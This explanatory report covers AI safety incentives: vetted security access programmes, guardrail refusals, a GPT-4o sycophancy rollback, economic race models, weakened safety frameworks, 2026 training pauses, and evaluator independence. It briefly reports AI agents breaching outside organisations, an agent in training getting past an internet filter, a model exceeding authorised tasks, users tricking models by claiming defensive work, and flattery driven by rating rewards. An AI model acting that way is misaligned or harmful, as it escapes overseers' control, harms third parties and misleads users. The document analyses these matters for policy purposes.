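A developer can avoid some of these refusals by checking who is asking. OpenAI does this through Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, which it split into two tiers in August 2026. Daybreak Blue switches off the filters around the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for approved defenders. Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. On OpenAI's test of advanced requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%, because the model itself is still trained to refuse.

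The 2.0% understates Blue's usefulness because the test mostly covers ways to break into systems, while Blue is meant for work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine, in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, that Blue solves the problem that Hugging Face's staff ran into.

OpenAI released Astra under a similar arrangement. The public version can review code for security flaws but blocks the creation of working attacks on them (exploits), according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, received the full capabilities first, with wider access to follow through Daybreak Blue. OpenAI declined to name the companies when Fortune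 (2026) asked. OpenAI expected the public safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden security help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Applicants give up time and privacy as well as money for this access. OpenAI verifies their identity, requires them to sign legal statements about how they will use the model, and monitors what they do. Since September 2026 it has also required individual members to use a physical security key, because a stolen Daybreak account would be valuable to an attacker. According to OpenAI's help page for Daybreak, approval also depends partly on how much an applicant can strengthen the wider security community. Individuals can apply, but that criterion probably favours established companies over freelance researchers and the volunteers who maintain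 much free software.

The checks also take time, so an organisation that first applies while it is under attack may be approved too late. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after Hugging Face had turned to GLM-5.2. OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in Daybreak credits, but these make the service cheaper only for those it admits.

OpenAI has a financial stake in these decisions because, Fortune reports, it regards sales for cyber defence as a critical revenue stream. This gives it a reason to build a good vetting system, since tiered access lets it sell capabilities that it would otherwise have to withhold from everyone. But it also has a reason to approve customers generously, because it loses a sale when it rejects an honest customer, while most of the damage from approving an attacker falls on strangers. A public scandal would hurt OpenAI, and a lawsuit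 might too. Outsiders cannot check how well it balances these incentives because it does not publish whom it admits.

### Moving to a less guarded model

Some users will look for another model instead of applying. *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, describes fears that American guardrails will drive customers to Chinese competitors. GLM-5.2 had already risen in the usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models. Freely downloadable models also gained ground quickly on Vercel, as described in the previous section.

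Price could explain most of that change. CNA notes that the Chinese models nearly match OpenAI's and Anthropic's at programming and cost less. If guardrails were driving the change, security work should have moved to open-weight models faster than other work, but neither set of figures separates security work from other work. Hugging Face is the clearest case of a customer that changed models because of a guardrail, and it did so for one investigation.

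Attackers can also switch models, which limits how much harm a guardrail prevents. Suppose an attack succeeds 40% of the time with the best guarded model and 30% of the time with the best open-weight model. A perfect guardrail would reduce the attacker's chance of success by only 10 percentage points, because the attacker would switch to the open-weight model. If the attack succeeded only 5% of the time with the open-weight model, the reduction would be 35 points. Strong guardrails therefore prevent the most harm when a model is far ahead of its open-weight competitors, and they prevent less as those competitors catch up.

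Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, argues in CNA that restricting defenders while attackers have capable models puts defenders at a disadvantage. The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers make the same complaint about Daybreak Blue. The argument is strong where open-weight models are nearly as good as the restricted ones. But it does not justify removing guardrails for everyone, because attackers have already fooled models by claiming to do defensive work. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told Reuters that developers should instead control who gets which capabilities. Daybreak does roughly this, and its success depends on admitting honest users quickly enough that they don't leave.

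### When users prefer the flattering answer

Users can also resist guardrails that exist for their own benefit. A sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear, even when this is false or bad for them. Users who enjoy flattering answers may rate them highly and keep using the model, so the market may fail to discourage sycophancy even though it harms the developer's own customers.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update changed how the model used memory and recent data, and added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

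Training can push a model towards flattery if user approval counts for too much of the reward. Suppose a user asks about putting all her savings into a doubtful business. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If approval counts for 20% of the reward, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6, even though the frank one still scores higher on the main signal.

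The update did well in most of OpenAI's checks before release. Automatic evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, which compares the ratings and usage of a small group given the new version with those of other users. If flattery makes people use a chatbot more, it will look like an improvement in such a test. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could confirm their suspicion. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' ratings and launched the update.

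The company finished releasing the update on 25 April. By 27 April it had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions, and the next day it began restoring the old version. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It mentioned no lawsuit or regulator when explaining why it restored the old version. User feedback had helped cause the problem and then helped end it within days, probably because the model's behaviour was extreme enough to notice. A milder increase in flattery could raise ratings and usage without prompting complaints.

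OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. The second promise matters more for incentives because it lets testers' doubts outweigh evidence that customers like the product. In 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra handles conversations better when the danger comes from the wider context, and applies age limits more consistently to users under 18. The safety overview gives no figures for either claim.

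The conflict is sharper for companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or fictional character, because the company earns money from the attachment that a guardrail would limit. Children may be especially poor judges of when that attachment is harming them. In October 2025, Character.AI, one of the best-known companion chatbot companies, announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which meant turning away young users who wanted to keep talking. Bereaved parents had already sued the company, and California's governor had signed a law on companion chatbots earlier that month. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. The timing doesn't show which of these pressures mattered most. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued it.

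## When does competition lead developers to test less and release sooner?

If every AI developer tested its models for an extra month, none would lose ground to the others, but no developer can count on its rivals to wait. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which companies or states rush out unsafe systems, tied for the highest severity score. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths) within five years if organisations carried on as usual, and 10% or less if they took practical precautions.

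These are opinions about a danger, not measurements of how much competition reduces testing. Economic models can at least show when a race should make developers careless, and some predict that developers will slow down even if no government requires it.

### Winning by taking fewer precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s or causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, so the losing teams' precautions do not reduce it.

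A team values its own success at 1 and any disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and a win is worth se more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous by ε. The gain, εse/μ, equals the loss, ε/n, when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

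Adding teams therefore increases the danger. A team with many rivals rarely wins, so it loses little by making its own victory riskier. The table applies the formulas to a race with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

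Information about rivals also raises the danger. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it is 0.3 ahead of the second team and e = 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it takes full precautions. AI companies publish benchmark scores, and their scores are often close, which is the dangerous case in this model.

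In some cases, having more teams or more information about rivals lowers the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. When e and μ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster with two teams is 67% if they know each other's capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own.

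### Slowing down when a rival can see it

Unlike the teams in that race, which choose their precautions once, real developers can watch a rival and change course. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

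Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from these remarks and model two firms that each decide when to stop developing for good. Further development risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither will develop past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If firms find out slowly, they may not be able to count on this response, and both may keep developing until the disaster happens.

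If two firms each suspect strongly enough that the other would never stop, they always race to disaster, even when both would have stopped. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also encourage each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible only when the most capable model gets ahead of it. Suppose that racing together raises both firms' profits by 10% a year and that safety research advances at half their top speed. Keeping pace with safety research would then raise profits by 5% a year, so racing adds an extra 5% a year. If racing carries an effective disaster risk above 5% a year, both firms would earn more by keeping pace with safety research.

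Each firm may still be tempted to break away, so the outcome depends on how large the risk is. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, either racing or pacing can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. When it is high, mutual racing can no longer persist. Pacing becomes harder if a firm can hide its most capable systems, because that firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

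Information about rivals can make a race more or less dangerous, depending on what developers learn. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to test less, whereas a firm that can see its rival slowing down can slow down too without falling behind. Benchmark scores mostly show how close the race is. To check whether a rival has paused, a developer would need some view of that rival's training runs.

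*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about self-restraint. In its model, players race however large the catastrophe would be. A company might do this if it expects its rival to press ahead regardless, since it would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it stopped. The disagreement is over whether one company's restraint changes what the others do.

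### How much of the racing comes from the contest for leadership?

A developer may race both to reach the market first and because it ignores the part of the danger that falls on others. These two reasons have different remedies, and Gan (2026) tries to separate them in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. In the model, a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

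Delay helps in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. Under a single rule binding every lab, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would be enough, because it would just make up for receiving profits later. A racing lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates, which raises the required reduction to 0.75 points. It also fears losing commercial leadership, which adds another 7.5 points. In total, the racing lab requires about 33 times the reduction needed under the common rule.

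The table shows the resulting chance of catastrophe under two assumptions about how dangerous full-speed development is. Gan's reported percentages imply the two figures marked "about".

| | If racing carries a 75% risk | If racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 75% | 25% |
| Speed no longer helps a lab win the market | 12% | about 10% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it creates | 33% | about 8% |
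| One rule sets every lab's research effort | 6% | 4% |

In the 75% case, the common rule lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. Removing the contest for leadership first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes 39%. The order matters because a lab that counts a third of the hazard weighs every private gain from speed three times as heavily relative to the hazard. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the 75% case and 44% in the 25% case.

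These figures all rest on assumptions rather than measurements. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that this would be their best choice. If labs race because they underestimate the danger, his method would still attribute their speed to the contest. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest would make the assumed split of computing power the labs' best choice. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risk estimates of 5 to 10%, but he argues that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such general estimates. A common rule would also achieve much less if it could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, leaving a 47% risk in the 75% case.

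The risk also rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan finds one way to slow the labs without a common rule, which is for all of them to publish every capability finding immediately, so that none can get ahead. In practice, labs would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use what they did publish.

Making labs do more safety work does not remove the reason to race. When Gan raises every lab's safety effort from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs respond by putting 75% into capability research instead of 50%. The risk still falls, from 75% to 54%.

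### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Each player ran an imaginary technology company against one competitor. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half.

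In each round, the two players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of Unsafe choices multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

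The table shows a player's expected points over nine rounds, the average length the rules imply, in the 60% group.

| | Rival always chooses Safe | Rival always chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player always chooses Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Player always chooses Unsafe | 48.6 | 27.2 |

A player choosing between these two strategies does better by matching the rival. But a player could do better than either strategy by choosing Unsafe just once against a rival who always chose Safe. That player would win the whole prize with less than a 7% chance of a setback, for an expected 103 points. The game therefore rewards a single Unsafe choice at least as much as it punishes recklessness.

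From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their competitor had done so. This more than doubled the odds in their simpler analyses, but the effect was smaller and just short of statistical significance in an analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs.

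The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis accounted for the player's first choice. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed, with slightly more risk-taking by players who were ahead.

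These results are weak evidence of how companies behave. The players were individuals competing for a few pounds. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident may hurt strangers. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one. The tendency to copy a rival's risky choice is the finding most worth testing on real companies, because several developers have written something similar into their safety rules.

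### Shorter tests and escape clauses

OpenAI is the clearest reported case of competition cutting into testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that the company had begun giving staff and outside groups days to test new models instead of the months they had before. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts could be true, because automated tests can repeat known checks quickly, while people may still need weeks to find a danger that nobody thought to check for.

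Safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out what safeguards their models need, also refer to competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 said that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

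As with open-weight models, a safeguard against misuse prevents less harm once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, which is a reasonable argument for such clauses. The argument works less well for accidents, because a rival's badly controlled agent doesn't make a company's own agent safer. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival should also prevent two companies from using the clause to undercut each other repeatedly. But the least careful developer still determines how far the others may lower their safeguards, and the company that wants to relax its safeguards decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was planning to rewrite its safety rules.

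Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that version 3.0 dropped this commitment and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The earlier pledge already had an exception in a footnote, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protections. The new policy relies more on publishing safety plans and regular risk reports.

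Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

Gan's figures suggest that Kaplan's claim is too strong. In the 75% case, one lab that slows to the pace of the common rule reduces the risk of catastrophe to 57%, partly because its rivals then slow down somewhat too. This reduction is large, though only 27% of what the common rule achieves. A company would resist doing this because, by the same formulas, its chance of winning the market would fall from one in three to about 1%.

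### Why did developers pause in 2026?

Developers stopped work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026 while their rivals carried on, so competition does not always override caution.

| Month in 2026 | Developer | What it stopped | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
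| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations, and riskier kinds of training for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models | An agent in training had got past an internet filter |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests |

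OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Press Trust of India linked OpenAI's September pause to the internet filter, while the Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report about GPT-6.1 Astra. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

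Commercial interest can explain the shelved release fairly well, because an agent that exceeds its instructions endangers customers, and OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra. The September training pause is harder to explain by sales alone, because OpenAI lost research time in the same month that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon.

Legal trouble gave OpenAI another reason to be careful. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September, and at the end of that month a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed a wider inquiry into AI companies. New federal rules were a less immediate threat, because President Trump publicly rejected AI guardrails in September. OpenAI's August pauses came before Hawley's investigation, but the company's lawyers may already have been worried about what its agents had done.

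There is less evidence of staff pressure. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and former employees of AI companies testified to the New York City Council in October. Neither event can have caused the August pauses, though employees may have argued for those pauses internally.

Concern about harm fits the details best, since the companies stopped the kinds of work in which their agents had misbehaved or might do so again. But after an agent broke into someone else's systems, a company worried only about lawsuits or its reputation would probably have stopped the same work. Pausing work over a danger that threatened only outsiders, and that nobody outside the company knew about, would be better evidence that a company cared about the harm itself.

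The pauses are therefore evidence against the claim that a developer will never slow down alone, but not against the race models as a whole. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leading firm may pause for purely selfish reasons once the danger to its own profits is high enough. The July breach may have persuaded OpenAI that the danger was higher than it had thought. Most of the pauses were also partial or short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after it restarted its largest training run.

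Public calls for a slower pace came in the same months. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Fudenberg and Koh record that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Neither company promised to slow down if the other did not, which is consistent with what Amodei and Hassabis had said in January.

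At the end of September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal safety controls and outside auditors. Gan points out that it contains no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. In November, he still described it as the industry's latest response. When Anthropic listed its shares that month, Amodei still promised to resist business pressure, but the companies had acted on their support for pacing through audits and individual decisions rather than a shared limit on speed.

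### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

A developer can pause alone without breaking competition law, but agreeing with competitors to pause is legally riskier. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, and judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, an approach called the rule of reason.

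*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways AI developers could cooperate: testing each other's models, reporting incidents to each other, sharing safety methods, pooling computing power, or agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. An agreed pause resembles an agreement to restrict output, because customers have to wait for better models. Sharing safety methods is easier to defend, but developers might reveal release dates or other commercial plans while doing so.

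If two developers agree to hold back their next models for six months, customers who would have switched to a better or cheaper model keep paying for the old ones, and neither developer has to worry about the other's launch. The pause might prevent a disaster or mainly protect profits, and both developers would call it a safety measure either way. Gan's common rule shows how similar a safety measure and an agreement to protect profits can be, because he calculates it by maximising the labs' joint profits, as a cartel would. The rule also moves computing power from research to serving customers, although Gan does not claim that customers would gain overall. Fudenberg and Koh note a related criticism of the September calls for pacing, that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

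A safety motive may not be enough to defend such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous, cut-price work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable. AI developers could try to distinguish their case by agreeing only on a test that every model must pass, leaving each developer free to compete on price and to release a model as soon as it passed. An agreement on release dates would be much harder to defend.

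Uncertainty about antitrust law can discourage cooperation that a court would have allowed. In 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators to clarify which kinds of safety coordination existing law permits. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter developers even if their fears are unfounded, and he proposes clearer guidance and legal safe harbours. Companies that want to avoid scrutiny also have a reason to exaggerate this legal risk. They can already adopt stricter tests individually, and US law generally lets competitors lobby together for a rule that would bind them all. The White House Accord does not remove the uncertainty, because its signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan notes that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

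## Can an evaluator be independent if the developer pays?

In the earlier certification example, developer A could charge more because buyers trusted its evaluator. Buyers would have less reason to trust an evaluator if every developer chose and paid its own and could replace it after a bad result. Evaluators also need a developer's permission to test unreleased models, read internal records and talk to staff, and the developer can refuse all of this to an evaluator it dislikes.

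### Why a paid evaluator might go easy

Suppose an evaluator earns $1m a year in profit from one developer and expects the work to last another five years. It then finds a serious fault. If it reports the fault, there is a 40% chance that the developer will hire someone else, so reporting costs the evaluator $2m on average. If it keeps quiet, there is a 5% chance that the fault will cause an accident and that people will learn what the evaluator hid. That would cost it $20m of business with other clients, so keeping quiet costs $1m on average, half as much as reporting.

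The usual defence of paid evaluation is that evaluators need a good reputation to stay in business. In this example, reputation keeps the evaluator honest if the chance of exposure exceeds 10%. But an evaluator worth only $8m cannot lose $20m, so the chance would have to exceed 25%. Exposure is also least likely when a dangerous fault rarely causes a disaster, because the model may run for years without one.

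A developer can even get a flattering result without anyone lying. Agent C in the certification example does $70,000 of expected damage a year. Suppose three honest evaluators estimate it at $55,000, $70,000 and $85,000 because their tests are imprecise. If C's developer sees all three results before deciding which to publish, buyers will see $55,000. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview of American bills, executive actions and industry plans, warns that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Honest evaluators will therefore often disagree, which makes it hard to tell when one is being lenient.

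Credit-rating agencies are the standard cautionary example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities paid agencies to rate those securities. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, writes that issuers shopped around for an agency that would approve their securities, which pushed competing agencies to be lenient. He expects the same pressure on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems or developers, as long as developers choose and pay them.

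Supporters of IVOs reply that the government can take away the licence of any IVO that grades too leniently. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on the big AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Weil answers that the government would need experts good enough to second-guess the evaluators, and that a shortage of such experts was the reason for using private evaluators. His objection is weaker if officials only have to check a sample of the evaluators' work.

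Supporters also cite UL, a private company that manufacturers pay to test their products. Weil accepts that this arrangement works, but he credits customers, who want serious tests because they are usually the people a faulty product would hurt. Much of the harm from frontier AI may fall on people who aren't customers. He would rather have insurers do the checking, since they would have to pay for their mistakes.

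### Random assignment in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on paid auditors comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. Many factories there must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator, and they normally choose and pay the auditor themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half to a new set of rules and left the others under the usual system.

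The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the factories under the new rules and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then back-checked the auditors' work by repeating a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot in the air). Back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the usual spread in readings), and the dirtiest factories cut the most. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under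 the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

In the example of the evaluator with a fault to report, random assignment removes the $2m cost of reporting it because the developer can no longer replace the evaluator. Back-checks raise the cost of hiding it, which would average $4m if they exposed one hidden fault in five. The Gujarat experiment introduced these changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed or whether random assignment would have worked without back-checks.

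AI evaluations would be harder to back-check than Gujarat's factory audits. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but a second AI evaluator would need the same access to the same model and might honestly reach a different conclusion. Gujarat also had many factories and auditors, whereas few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. If a state assigned five developers at random among four evaluators, every evaluator would expect to be assigned to every developer again within a few years, and might want to stay on good terms with all of them.

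The experiment suggests that developers could safely provide the money if they did not choose who received it. A compulsory levy on all developers could pay for a central fund like the one in Gujarat.

### Bounties and vigilant payments

Even a central fund must decide what to pay evaluators for. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) show in *Both Eyes Open* that rewarding them for each unsafe developer they catch can fail. In their model, the government licenses private evaluators (the paper calls them regulators) and every developer must use one. An evaluator can be thorough, which costs it 1 unit, or cursory, which costs nothing. A thorough evaluator catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time, and a cursory one never does. Developers see how thorough their evaluator is before deciding whether to take precautions.

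The government cannot tell the two kinds of evaluator apart. If it paid both the same fee, both would be cursory, since that is cheaper. Bova and colleagues compare two other rules:

- Under a bounty, an evaluator receives a payment g only when it catches an unsafe developer.
- Under a vigilant payment, every evaluator receives g, but the government takes it back if the evaluator missed an unsafe developer.

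The table shows what an evaluator earns on average when g is 1.2, the value in the paper's main simulations.

| How developers behave | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, cursory | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, cursory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the evaluator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most because it covers the developers whose behaviour the evaluator can change. A thorough evaluator makes them safe, so it has no unsafe developer to catch and earns no bounty, however large the bounty is. It loses 1, while a cursory evaluator loses nothing. With a vigilant payment, the thorough evaluator keeps its payment of 1.2 and makes a profit of 0.2, while the cursory evaluator loses its payment because it failed to notice that its developer was unsafe.

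Vigilant payments do worse in the other rows. If developers are always safe, a cursory evaluator keeps the full 1.2, so evaluators can become complacent. If developers are always unsafe, 1.2 is too little to make thorough work worthwhile. The model squares the detection rate, as if the evaluator had to catch two competing developers to keep its money, and the chance of that is only 36%. The payment would have to exceed 2.78, while a bounty would have to exceed only 1.67. Bounties could therefore work better at first in a market full of reckless developers, but they would stop rewarding good evaluation once it led developers to behave safely.

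Bova and colleagues also simulated a market in which evaluators and developers copy whoever is earning more. With bounties, evaluators' checks stayed cursory and developers stayed unsafe wherever precautions were worthwhile for society but not for the developers. With vigilant payments, many but not all evaluators became thorough. Very large payments kept evaluators thorough even where the risks were low, which slowed useful development for little gain in safety.

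In the model, the government always finds out when an evaluator has missed something. Suppose instead that it finds out with probability q. In the bottom row, a cursory evaluator then keeps its payment with probability 1 − q, so being thorough is worthwhile only if q × g is greater than 1. With a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover more than 83% of the misses. With a payment of 5, it would have to discover just over 20%, so a generous payment can make up for weak government monitoring. But some monitoring is essential, and an unsafe AI developer may do no visible harm for years. Back-checks like those in Gujarat could find some of the misses before an accident reveals them.

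### Influence without a fee

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, shows that an evaluator can refuse payment and still depend on developers. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The investigators did much of the analysis with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

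METR has other sources of money. CNBC reports that it raised about $71m in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6m in contributions in all of 2024. But it still depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). An evaluator in this position may soften a report for much the same reason as one paid by the developer.

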